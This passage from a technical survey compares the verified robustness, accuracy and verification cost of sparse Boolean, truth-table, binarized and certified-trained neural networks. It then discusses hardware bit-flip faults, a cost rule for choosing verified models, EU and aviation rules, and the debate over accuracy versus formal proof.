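These experiments suggest that much of the earlier accuracy loss on photographs came from how researchers trained and wired the networks, not from using small tables. Wiring had the largest measured effect, since replacing the teacher's wiring with random wiring in the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy by 15.6 points. With the teacher's wiring and a one-bit stream, the same network would still score about 87.7%, slightly more than the best network trained as gates.

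Part of the gain may come from size. The smallest converted network with a published gate count has 670 million gates, 11 times as many as the best network trained as gates. Nobody has trained a gate network of that size from scratch. Park and colleagues found that gate networks soon stop improving as they get wider, so size is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Besides using tables, every ResoLUT unit adds up many bits, as in a binarized network, so the conversion brings back some of the arithmetic that gate networks leave out. The results show that four-input tables can replace multiplications with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that a circuit without internal sums could be equally accurate.

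### The price for a SAT solver

Fojcik and colleagues aim for fast hardware and do not prove robustness or any other property of their networks. The finished network is an exact integer circuit, so a proof about it is possible in principle. It would have to be a new proof, because the converted network only approximates its teacher and a property proved for the teacher might not hold for the tables.

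The standard 20-layer CIFAR-10 network has 13.3 billion gates, so two copies could need about 106 billion clauses, roughly 15 million times as many as the largest logic gate network verified so far. The tables still use far fewer gates than the teacher's arithmetic would. The teacher performs about 400 million multiplications per image, which would take 128 billion gates at 320 gates each.

The gate count understates the difficulty because so many of the gates count votes. The layer sizes imply about 1.4 million counters per image, most of which count as many as 1,280 bits each. The trees account for at most 5.3 billion gates, so the counters and other arithmetic make up more than half of the circuit. When Kresse and colleagues enlarged different parts of their networks, increasing the number of counted bits slowed the solver most. The sorting networks they used would take at least 48,000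 gates for one 1,280-bit counter, or more than 60 billion gates for the whole image.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that handles counting rules directly, as Jia and Rinard had done. Such a solver would help only partly with ResoLUT, because a comparator that reads the stream tests a sum of several counts, each with its own scale. The solver would also have to handle weighted sums.

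Smaller versions are closer to what a solver can handle, but still far too large. Fojcik and colleagues put an eight-layer network on a reprogrammable chip, using an eighth of the usual number of trees, a narrower stream and other savings. It reached 90.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and processed 189,000 images per second. An earlier network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 was 0.9 percentage points more accurate but processed 122,000 images per second on a different chip. The converted network still uses 670 million gates per image.

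Shrinking the counters lowers accuracy gradually. With an eighth of the trees, the 20-layer network counts 160 bits per channel instead of 1,280, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 95.59% to 91.99%. Counting only the last table of each tree, instead of all five, lowered the eight-layer network's accuracy by 1.6 points. Fojcik and colleagues kept counting all five because counting fewer doesn't reduce the number of tables in the network. Counting only the last table could be worthwhile for verification, since it makes these counters five times smaller, but nobody has measured its effect on solving time.

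## Verified accuracy compared with binarized and conventional networks

People who need a proof of robustness can also choose conventional networks trained to be provable. On CIFAR-10, the best of these classifies 66% of the test images correctly with a proof that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the answer. The highest figure reported for a sparse Boolean network appears to be 32%. However, proofs for sparse Boolean networks take a fraction of a second per image, while those for conventional networks may take minutes.

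### Truth-table networks

In *Truth Table Net* (2024), Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues built a convolutional network from filters small enough to write out as truth tables. Benamira also led the work on truth-table rules for tabular data described earlier.

Each filter takes at most 16 bits as input and outputs one. It is a small convolutional network with two layers of real-valued weights and a nonlinear function between them, trained by gradient descent. After training, the researchers enumerate the filter's truth table, as in LogicNets. The table has at most 65,536 rows and applies at every position in the image.

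One example in the paper is a filter with 20 weights that reads four bits, *x*₀ to *x*₃. Running it on all 16 possible inputs gives a truth table in which only 0, 0, 0, 1 returns one. The filter is therefore equivalent to the rule "*x*₃ and none of the others", which takes five clauses. For truth tables with up to 12 inputs, a standard algorithm finds the most compact formula of this kind.

A version with 12-input tables reached 70.75% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.14% for the best gate network of 2022, but it needed 189 million gates, 37 times as many. Putting an ordinary floating-point convolution in front of the tables raised accuracy to 84.63%. That network also grew to 1.2 billion gates, so the convolution may not account for all of the gain. A SAT solver would also have to handle the convolution's floating-point arithmetic.

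Accuracy gains shrink as the tables grow. In networks with such a first layer, going from 4 to 8 inputs per table raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.2%, while going from 20 to 24 raised it only from 87.8% to 89.1%. Each step multiplies the number of rows per table by 16.

The fast published proofs are for a simpler network than the one that reached 70.75%. The simpler network has nine-input tables and a final layer with one-bit weights, and its clean accuracy is 49.23% when trained for changes of 2/255.

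### Milliseconds against minutes

Benamira and colleagues summarize their verification time as about 10 milliseconds per proof, compared with about 100 seconds for conventional networks. Their detailed results show a smaller gap. They ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for conventional networks, on seven benchmarks from the annual verification competition. It averaged 96 seconds on the MNIST problems and 175 seconds on the CIFAR-10 problems, and timed out on 13% and 27% of them, respectively. The truth-table network averaged 0.06 and 0.14 seconds with no timeouts. At that rate, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take 140 seconds, ten times the 14 seconds that the paper states.

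The speed-up is still more than a thousandfold, but both the networks and the solvers differ. The competition ranks verifiers on given networks, whereas Benamira and colleagues changed the network, and they acknowledge that the results can't be compared directly for this reason. The speed-up also doesn't account for how many images each network classifies correctly.

### Binarized networks and their wide sums

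Binarized networks are a closer comparison because a SAT solver can also verify them exactly. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* introduced the SAT encoding in 2017, but early verifiers were too slow to measure robustness meaningfully. In 2020, Jia and Rinard published the first exact robustness results for convolutional binarized networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At a perturbation bound of 2/255, their larger CIFAR-10 network had 47.35% clean accuracy and 30.49% verified accuracy, both about two percentage points below the truth-table network.

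The wide sums in their units remain the main difficulty. Under a bound from Shi and colleagues, the decision diagram for the 784-input unit described earlier can have up to about 920,000 nodes, whereas a nine-input truth table has 512 rows.

Jia and Rinard made verification easier by removing connections during training, and found that the effect depended on which layers lost them. They compared two MNIST networks that had each lost more than 80% of their weights. In one, the first convolutional layer had lost only 16%, and the solver averaged 756 seconds on 40 test images. In the other, every layer had lost at least 83%, and the solver averaged 0.002 seconds. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 97.59% and 97.35%. This is good evidence that sparsity in every layer makes exact verification easier, and it need not reduce accuracy much on an easy task.

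A larger network also needed lower thresholds. A rule such as "at most 3 of 100 bits are one" is settled as soon as the solver finds a fourth bit equal to one, but with a threshold of 50 the solver may have to fix most of the bits first. Jia and Rinard therefore penalized thresholds above 5 during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the strongest penalty cut the average threshold from 124 to about 2 and the average solving time from more than 200 seconds to 0.009 seconds. Clean accuracy fell from 53.91% to 35.17%, compared with a drop of only 2.6 points on MNIST under the same penalty.

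Sparse Boolean networks limit the inputs of each unit by design, so their hidden layers need no such penalty. Benamira and colleagues tried nine general SAT solvers on their MNIST network and found average solving times between 0.8 and 3.3 milliseconds. They cite 242 milliseconds for MiniSat, another general solver, on Jia and Rinard's binarized network. The networks differ in more than the width of their sums, but the shorter solving times are consistent with the theory. Truth-table networks still involve counting because their final layer is a vote. MiniCard, the fastest of the nine solvers, has built-in support for counting rules.

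With Jia and Rinard's own solver, most of the total time is spent building the formula rather than solving it. On the larger CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, building took 0.165 seconds per image and solving took 0.01. The truth-table network's shorter total time, 0.06 seconds against 0.175, is therefore weak evidence that its formula is easier to solve.

An exact solver that finishes on every image also measures robustness exactly, because it finds either a proof or a counterexample for each one. Attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. Jia and Rinard trained one CIFAR-10 network against projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the error. The network still classified 22.79% of the test images correctly under this attack, but the solver verified only 11.13% as robust at 8/255. Better gradients during training raised the verified figure to 20.08%,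 and training on counterexamples from the solver raised it to 22.55%.

### How binary inputs change the claim

A SAT solver works on the circuit's input bits, so the input encoding determines which changes to the original image a proof covers.

Jia and Rinard round each colour value in a pixel to steps of 2ε, where ε is the largest change allowed. At ε = 8/255, the step is 16/255, which leaves 17 brightness levels. The range of allowed values is exactly one step wide, so a colour value can round to at most two neighbouring levels, and the solver needs only one free bit per colour value. The proof still covers every original image within 8/255 because the rounding is part of the classifier. But the networks for 2/255 and 8/255 are different models, since their inputs have 65 and 17 levels respectively.

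Benamira and colleagues write that their input processing matches Jia and Rinard's, but in the caption of their speed comparison they describe a network with no input processing. It is therefore unclear how that network's input bits relate to the pixel changes in the competition.

Nina Narodytska and colleagues (2019) verified a binarized network on black-and-white digits, allowing at most 20 pixels to switch. Benamira and colleagues list this result beside proofs for brightness changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, but neither property implies the other. If the threshold between black and white is 0.5, a brightness change of 0.1 can flip every pixel between 0.4 and 0.6. An image could have no such pixels or several hundred. Switching 20 pixels from black to white, however, may change the brightness of each by as much as 1.

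Shi and colleagues also define robustness as the number of bits that must flip before the answer changes. They average it over all possible inputs and find that two digit classifiers with very high accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Most possible inputs look like random noise, so the average may be a poor measure of robustness on real digits.

Thermometer codes have a similar effect. In the toy alarm monitor, the thresholds are 0.25 apart, and the proof allows each measurement to cross one threshold. This covers every change of up to 0.25 and some much larger ones, such as a rise from 0.26 to 0.74, which crosses only the middle threshold. To prove robustness for a smaller physical change, an engineer would let a bit flip only if the original measurement is close enough to that bit's threshold.

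### Certified training of conventional networks

*Certified training* prepares a conventional network for verification by including approximate proofs in training. The usual tool is *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest value is 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9, and its highest is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. The next layer receives this range as input.

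The ranges are safe but loose, because the method ignores how units depend on one another. If two units both copy *a*, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess grows from layer to layer.

Training takes the lowest possible output score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others, and reduces the error in that worst case. Networks trained on tighter bounds usually turn out worse, apparently because the error then changes less smoothly as the weights change.

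Training on intervals alone lowers clean accuracy a great deal, so recent methods mix the interval error with an error on attacked images:

α × (interval error) + (1 − α) × (error under attack).

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes AD-CERT, a 2026 method that replaces the second error with a comparison to a teacher. The teacher is trained only against attacks, and the student has to match the teacher's class probabilities even when the student's image has been altered. On Tiny-ImageNet, reducing α made the student more accurate on clean images. It also raised verified accuracy at first, but verified accuracy collapsed when α became too small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a similar teacher, but the student learns from the labels and also imitates the teacher's last hidden layer.

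After training, a slower verifier with tighter bounds checks each test image.

These networks also lose a lot of accuracy to become provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher for AD-CERT had 88.67% clean accuracy and the student had 79.21%. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% and the student 53.69%, a loss of almost 20 points. The total loss is larger because training against attacks had already made the teachers less accurate. The students are 12 and 38 points less accurate than ResNet-20, which reaches 91.25% without protection.

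The students are less accurate than their teachers, but their robustness can be proved for many more images. With up to 600 seconds per image, De Palma could prove a teacher's robustness for 1.2% of the first 500 test images at 2/255 and for none at 8/255. On the same images, the students reached 64.4% at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255.

SortNet, a 2022 design by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses layers that cannot enlarge a change to the input, so a large enough margin between the top class's score and the others proves that a small change cannot alter the prediction. Its verified accuracy is still higher than that of ReLU networks at a perturbation size of 8/255, but lower at 2/255.

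### The figures side by side

The table lists accuracies and times per image. "Rounded" marks networks whose input rounding depends on the perturbation size. A dash means the published comparison gives no value.

| Model | Date | Task and perturbation | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth tables, Benamira and colleagues | 2024 | MNIST, 0.1, rounded | 98.33% | 95.12% | 0.012 s |
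| Binarized, Jia and Rinard | 2020 | MNIST, 0.1, rounded | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0.11 s |
| Binarized, Narodytska and colleagues | 2019 | MNIST, up to 20 switched pixels | 96.00% | 20.00% | 5 s |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | – |
| Truth tables | 2024 | MNIST, 0.3, rounded | 97.43% | 66.24% | 0.065 s |
| Binarized, Jia and Rinard | 2020 | MNIST, 0.3, rounded | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.12 s |
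| AD-CERT | 2026 | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | – |
| Truth tables | 2024 | CIFAR-10, 2/255, rounded | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 s |
| Binarized, Jia and Rinard | 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2/255, rounded | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0.18 s |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | – |
| De Palma, average of six runs | 2026 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% | Up to 600 s |
| Competition network, Ladner and colleagues | 2026 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Up to 1,000 s |
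| Truth tables | 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, rounded | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 s |
| Binarized, Jia and Rinard | 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, rounded | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.18 s |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | – |
| De Palma, average of six runs | 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% | Up to 600 s |
| SortNet | 2022 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |
| Truth tables with 12 inputs | 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 70.75% | – | – |
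| Convolutional gate network | 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 86.29% | – | – |
| ResoLUT | 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 95.66% | – | – |

At 2/255, the truth-table network trails the best conventional network by 34 points in both clean and verified accuracy. At 8/255, it trails AD-CERT by 23 points in clean accuracy and 15 in verified accuracy. The gap is modest only on MNIST with small input changes, where it is 3.4 points in verified accuracy.

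At 8/255, the truth-table network's main weakness is that it misclassifies too many clean images. Of the images it classifies correctly, 68% are proven robust, compared with 67% for AD-CERT. At 2/255, the shares are 66% and 82%, so there the truth-table network is also less robust on the images it classifies correctly.

Some of the difference comes from network size and progress in training. Jia and Rinard make a closer comparison, between their binarized networks and real-valued ones of the same layout that Xiao and colleagues had verified in 2019. At 2/255, the smaller real-valued network had 61.12% clean and 45.93% verified accuracy, while the binarized one had 46.58% and 26.13%. At 8/255, the real-valued network led by only 2.7 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 in verified accuracy. Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracies comparable in most cases, which is a fair description of the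 results at 8/255 but hardly of those at 2/255. Verification took about a minute per image for the real-valued networks and about 0.03 seconds for the binarized ones.

Since 2019, better training and larger networks have raised the verified accuracy of conventional networks by 15 to 20 points on both CIFAR-10 tests. Nobody appears to have put the same effort into Boolean networks. Benamira and colleagues list dedicated robustness training as future work, but it is unknown how much of the current gap such training could close.

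### A single figure per method can mislead

Most papers on certified training report one configuration of each method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for verified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched 300 configurations per method and benchmark and kept those that no other configuration beat on both measures. Tuned this way, an older method gained almost six points of clean accuracy at 2/255 over its best published result. At 8/255, all methods performed about equally well. The AD-CERT comparison fits this finding, since plain interval training reaches 35.28% verified accuracy at 8/255, only 0.56 points less than AD-CERT.

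A more serious problem is that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, every result was worse. Each proof remains valid, but the networks would probably score below the published percentages on new images.

Reruns can also change a ranking. In its summary, AD-CERT claims a gain of up to 5.40 points over De Palma's approach of distilling a teacher's inner features. In that comparison, De Palma's method was rerun with AD-CERT's teacher and settings and reached 59.80% verified accuracy. De Palma's own network reached 64.60%, which reduces the lead to about half a point, and its clean accuracy was more than two points higher than AD-CERT's.

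With the mildest penalty on thresholds, Jia and Rinard's Boolean network had 40.80% clean accuracy and 19.28% verified accuracy at 8/255. With the strongest penalty, clean accuracy was 5.6 points lower, at 35.17%, and verified accuracy was 0.8 points higher, at 20.08%. Reporting only the second network's results would hide this tradeoff.

The figures for conventional networks also depend on the verifier being correct. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five verifiers on networks that are robust by construction. One construction uses the difference ReLU(*s* + 2) − ReLU(*s* + 1), which is never negative. If *s* lies between −3 and 3, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately allows values down to −4 and has to do extra work to find the proof. Troxell and colleagues found several numerical tolerance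 problems and one programming error in popular verifiers. These findings do not show that any accuracy in the table is wrong. SAT proofs about Boolean circuits avoid the numerical problems, but SAT solvers can also contain programming errors.

### The missing figures for large Boolean networks

The last three rows of the table list the Boolean networks with the highest clean accuracy, and none has a published verified accuracy. The proofs by Kresse and colleagues cover global properties on tabular data, so they do not give a verified accuracy on images.

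Proving local robustness for a mid-sized gate network may be more feasible than its gate count suggests. The network with 3.08 million gates from *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* has three thresholds per colour value and 71.01% clean accuracy. Under perturbations of up to 2/255, an input bit can flip only if its colour value lies within 2/255 of the bit's threshold. If brightness is spread evenly, about 5% of colour values are that close to a threshold, so roughly 145 of the 9,216 input bits can change. Gates that depend only on bits that cannot change become constants, and the solver can remove them.

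A local proof needs only one copy of the network, so the gates take at most 12.3 million clauses before simplification. The vote counters would remain, and even 145 free bits have far too many combinations to check one by one. The network's verified accuracy could also be low, because its training did not include attacks or worst-case bounds.

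## When lower accuracy is acceptable in safety-critical systems

A less accurate model is the better choice when the failures its proof rules out would cause more harm than its extra errors. That depends on which properties the proof covers, how often an unverified model would violate them in use, and how harmful each kind of failure is.

### What a proof covers and leaves out

A proof about a sparse Boolean network shows that one circuit satisfies a property, written as a formula, on every input the formula allows. In the fairness experiments of Kresse and colleagues, the two inputs being compared could differ only in sensitive attributes such as gender, ethnicity or age. One of their smallest German Credit networks passed the test for age at every confidence threshold. This doesn't show that the network approves the right applicants, because a network that approves every applicant would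 also pass, as would one in which no gate reads the age bits.

Robustness proofs have the same limit. They show that a network's answer stays the same across a region of inputs, not that the answer is correct, so a network can be provably robust and still wrong over the whole region.

Engineers also can't prove requirements that they never thought to write down, or that can't be stated in terms of the circuit's inputs. The toy alarm monitor reads only temperature and vibration. If an oil leak raises neither, no property stated over the monitor's six input bits can require an alarm for that leak.

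Faults in a sensor or encoder can produce inputs that the formula rules out. The toy monitor provably sounds the alarm whenever its two measurements together exceed at least three thresholds. A temperature of 0.55 exceeds two thresholds and a vibration of 0.30 exceeds one, so all four gates output zero, and the tie goes to alarm. If the comparator for the lowest temperature threshold sticks at zero, the temperature code becomes 0, 1, 0. The NAND gate then outputs one, which counts toward "normal", and the alarm stays off. The proof is still correct because it covers only valid codes, and 0, 1, 0 is not valid.

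The clauses that exclude such codes can also run on the device as a fault check. They would catch this fault, but they would miss a sensor that reads 0.2 too low, because that error turns one valid code into another.

A proof of global robustness covers all valid inputs, so it still holds if the machine moves to a hotter factory, even if the monitor becomes less accurate there. Local robustness proofs cover only inputs near particular test inputs, so verified accuracy can fall when operating conditions change the inputs.

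Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, met several of these limits in a fault detector for satellites. The detector looks for friction faults in reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. A program fits a friction model to the measurements and summarizes the changes in friction as histograms. Two ReLU networks with ten hidden units each then grade two of the four fault types by urgency. These networks are small enough that the verifier Marabou always reaches an answer.

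The researchers could not verify the program that produces the histograms, so they made ten noisy copies of each recording, ran the program on every copy, and noted the lowest and highest value in each histogram bin. Marabou then checked all histograms within those ranges. The ranges may leave out histograms that real noise would produce and include some that it never would. The proof is therefore exact for the networks, but its connection to sensor noise depends on ten copies of each recording. Using 100 copies widened the ranges by about 2% and took roughly nine times as much computation.

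Even from this partial proof, the engineers learned that scaling the signal by more than 2% often changed the urgency grade, though the networks were much better at detecting that a fault existed. The heart monitor described earlier has the same gap between its circuit and the physical signal.

### The verified circuit can be the deployed one

Gate networks avoid the rounding that can invalidate a proof about a conventional network. The formula used in the proof and the chip can come from the same list of gates. Chip-design tools rearrange gates to save space, but a SAT-based equivalence check can prove that the new circuit computes the same function. That check must cover the encoder and the vote counters.

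The hardware can still fail later, since radiation, heat and low supply voltage can flip stored bits. To measure how much accuracy different networks lose when this happens, Bacellar and colleagues flipped each stored bit independently with a fixed probability, repeating the test about 100 times per setting. The tasks were small: recognizing digits, images of clothing, spoken keywords and the sounds of faulty machines.

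| Share of stored bits flipped | Floating-point networks | Binarized networks | Lookup-table networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Fall to random guessing | Still usable | No measurable loss |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 62 points lost | Near the limit of usefulness | Almost no loss |
| 1 in 10 | Random guessing | Random guessing | About 2 points lost |
| 1 in 5 | Random guessing | Random guessing | About 8 points lost |
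| 1 in 2 | Random guessing | Random guessing | Random guessing |

Floating-point networks fail early because a few bit flips do enormous damage. The study's basic network has 256 hidden units, which on MNIST means about 204,000 stored numbers. When one bit in 100,000 flips, the highest exponent bit flips in about two of these numbers. In a small weight, this flip multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

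A flipped bit in a lookup table affects only the input pattern that reads it. Bacellar and colleagues stress that this is one pattern in 2ᴷ for a table with *K* inputs. But larger tables have more bits that can flip, so at a given per-bit flip rate, the bit being read is equally likely to be wrong in a table of any size.

The final vote can still pick the correct class despite many of the remaining errors. Suppose each class has a block of 100 tables, and the correct class leads by 60 votes to 40. If a tenth of the tables return the wrong bit, the expected result is 58 to 42. If a fifth do, it is 56 to 44, and the expected lead disappears only when half are wrong.

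The experiment assumes that flips are independent. Real faults can also affect a whole row of memory or come in bursts, and Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas don't predict the damage from such faults. On a reprogrammable chip, the memory also stores the wiring, which the experiment left intact.

Even if accuracy stays stable, a proved property may no longer hold after a single bit flips, because the flip produces a different circuit that the proof doesn't cover. Engineers could include such faults in the formula by adding a variable for each stored bit to represent whether it has flipped, and allowing at most one flip. A network with 900 gates has 3,600 such bits. No one appears to have published a proof that covers bit flips in a logic gate network.

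### A rule for choosing between two models

Suppose an operator can use a verified model or a more accurate one without a proof. The verified model is preferable when

extra error rate × cost of an error < rate of violations removed × cost of a violation.

An error here is an ordinary mistake, such as an unnecessary inspection. A violation occurs when the model breaks the proved property in actual use, such as an alarm switching off because of a negligible change in a reading.

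If the verified model makes one extra error per 100 cases, and each error causes a loss of 1, the extra errors add an average loss of 0.01 per case. If a violation causes a loss of 100, the break-even rate is one violation per 10,000 cases. Verification prevents five times as much loss as the extra errors cause if the unverified model breaks the property once in 2,000 cases, but only a tenth as much if it does so once in 100,000.

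The break-even rate changes in proportion to each part of the rule:

| Change to the example | Break-even violations per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The verified model loses 0.8 points of accuracy instead of 1 | 0.8 |
| The proof covers only 40% of cases | 2.5 |
| A tenth of the extra errors are missed failures that cost 20 each | 2.9 |
| A violation costs 10,000 | 0.01 |

Kresse and colleagues measured the 0.8-point loss on the Adult data when they shrank the output layer to speed up verification. The 40% row applies to confidence-based proofs, which cover only inputs above the proved threshold. The figure is based on the assumption that violations are spread evenly over all cases.

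Accuracy can also hide serious mistakes, as it did for the rarer heartbeats, so an operator needs to know how often missed failures and false alarms each occur and how serious each one is. The operator should count a violation only once if it already appears as an error in the test data.

### When nobody knows the violation rate

The violation rate is usually the hardest number to obtain. A SAT solver can show that a counterexample exists, but not how often, if ever, one will occur.

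If a model is tested on *n* independent cases without a violation, its true violation rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ruling out the break-even rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a violation. The Adult test set has about 9,200 people, so a model with no violations there could still have a true rate of up to 3.3 per 10,000, and the operator wouldn't know which model is better.

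An operator who is unsure of the violation rate can use the average of the plausible rates, weighted by their probabilities, because the expected loss is proportional to the rate. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90% chance that violations occur once in a million cases and a 10% chance that they occur once in 500. The average is about two per 10,000, twice the break-even rate. The rule then favours the verified model, even though the operator thinks the proof will probably be unnecessary.

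When a system faces attackers, its violation rate depends on how often they attack, because they look for counterexamples and reuse them. A good record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of what that rate will be.

Testing can't establish the lowest failure rates. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. A proof can rule out one cause of failure completely, but the total failure rate also includes every cause the proof doesn't cover.

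### What rules and standards require

Current rules require both accuracy and robustness, but none of those considered here requires formal proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through redundancy such as a backup or fail-safe plan.

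The article sets no minimum accuracy. A provider could offer a proof as evidence of robustness, but the article doesn't say how much accuracy the provider may give up for robustness. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

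According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

For aircraft, the requirements come through aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March, the agency's responses were still pending in September, and a second proposal will follow.

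Until those rules are final, EASA's main technical document is its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. A proposed third issue adds advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. Under the guidance, proof is a possible way to show compliance. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, which examines how proofs could support requirements such as the stability of a trained model.

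SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the draft, which covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, and the draft excludes the two most critical levels, A and B. The committee calls its approach performance-based because safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

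The presentation doesn't mention formal proof or offer a higher level to models that have one. According to Longuet and colleagues, the draft does include local robustness, under the name "stability". In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, and EUROCAE lists supporting information for June 2027.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to aviation's main software standard, lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with formal analysis. Machine learning is harder to fit into this system. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show how it handles invalid inputs and degraded sensors. A proved property is a documented requirement, but the individual gates of a trained network don't correspond to any requirement.

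For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in AI components. Manufacturers have to build a safety argument supported by evidence, and the document's stated scope contains no requirement for formal proof. ISO 26262, the older standard for conventional car electronics, recommends formal verification of software at its two highest risk levels.

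A proof can therefore strengthen a safety case under these rules, but it does not excuse a model that misses its accuracy target.

### The dispute over accuracy and proof

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that people often have to give up accuracy to use a simple model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. More generally, she argues that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

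The near-ties on tabular data described earlier support her claim, though photographs are a different kind of data. But Rudin defends models that people can understand, which is a stronger requirement than verifiability. A solver may easily check a circuit of 900 gates that no person could follow. Her argument also sets a higher standard for gate networks, because three rules that predict as well as the circuit would be easier to verify and explain.

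Advocates of provable guarantees accept a greater loss of performance because tests only sample a system's behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to provide such guarantees by combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. The paper treats each part as a matter of degree, so a guarantee with a limited world model still has some value. Proofs about logic gate networks are among the weaker guarantees in this range, since they model the circuit but not the world around it.

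Critics reply that the most important properties can't be specified. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while models of the physical world are incomplete and measurements of it are imprecise. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry favour formal methods, but in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) they describe a similar problem, that nobody can write a formula over pixels that defines a pedestrian. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system, such as requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from every object. This avoids defining a pedestrian, but the proof then needs a model of the car, its sensors and the road.

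This objection is strongest for images, where researchers usually settle for proving that small pixel changes don't alter the answer. It is weaker for tables of measurements, where each input bit has a meaning, so an engineer can write "the alarm sounds above this temperature and this vibration" directly as a formula. Sparse Boolean networks also lose the least accuracy on such tables, so the case for using them is strongest there.

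Others object that rejecting a more accurate model leads to more deaths. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that carefully validating a medical system's accuracy matters more than explaining its reasoning. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. The same reasoning applies to proofs. If an unverified model correctly diagnoses one more patient in every 100 than a verified one, insisting on a proof harms that patient.

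Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) similarly found in *The Enemy of Good* that, in most of their scenarios, allowing automated cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

Supporters of proofs can answer that a trial measures common outcomes well but may miss a rare, severe failure, as the 30,000-case calculation above shows. The two sides then disagree about the violation rate, which can differ between applications. The same proof is worth more for an implanted device that acts on its own than for a diagnostic model whose answers a doctor reviews, because the doctor notices most violations and the device has nobody to catch them.

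### Combining a verified circuit with an accurate network

Engineers can sometimes use both models. In the simplest design, the alarm sounds if either the toy monitor or a more accurate network triggers it. The network can only add alarms, so the combined system keeps the property proved for the monitor, that the alarm sounds whenever three or more thresholds are crossed.

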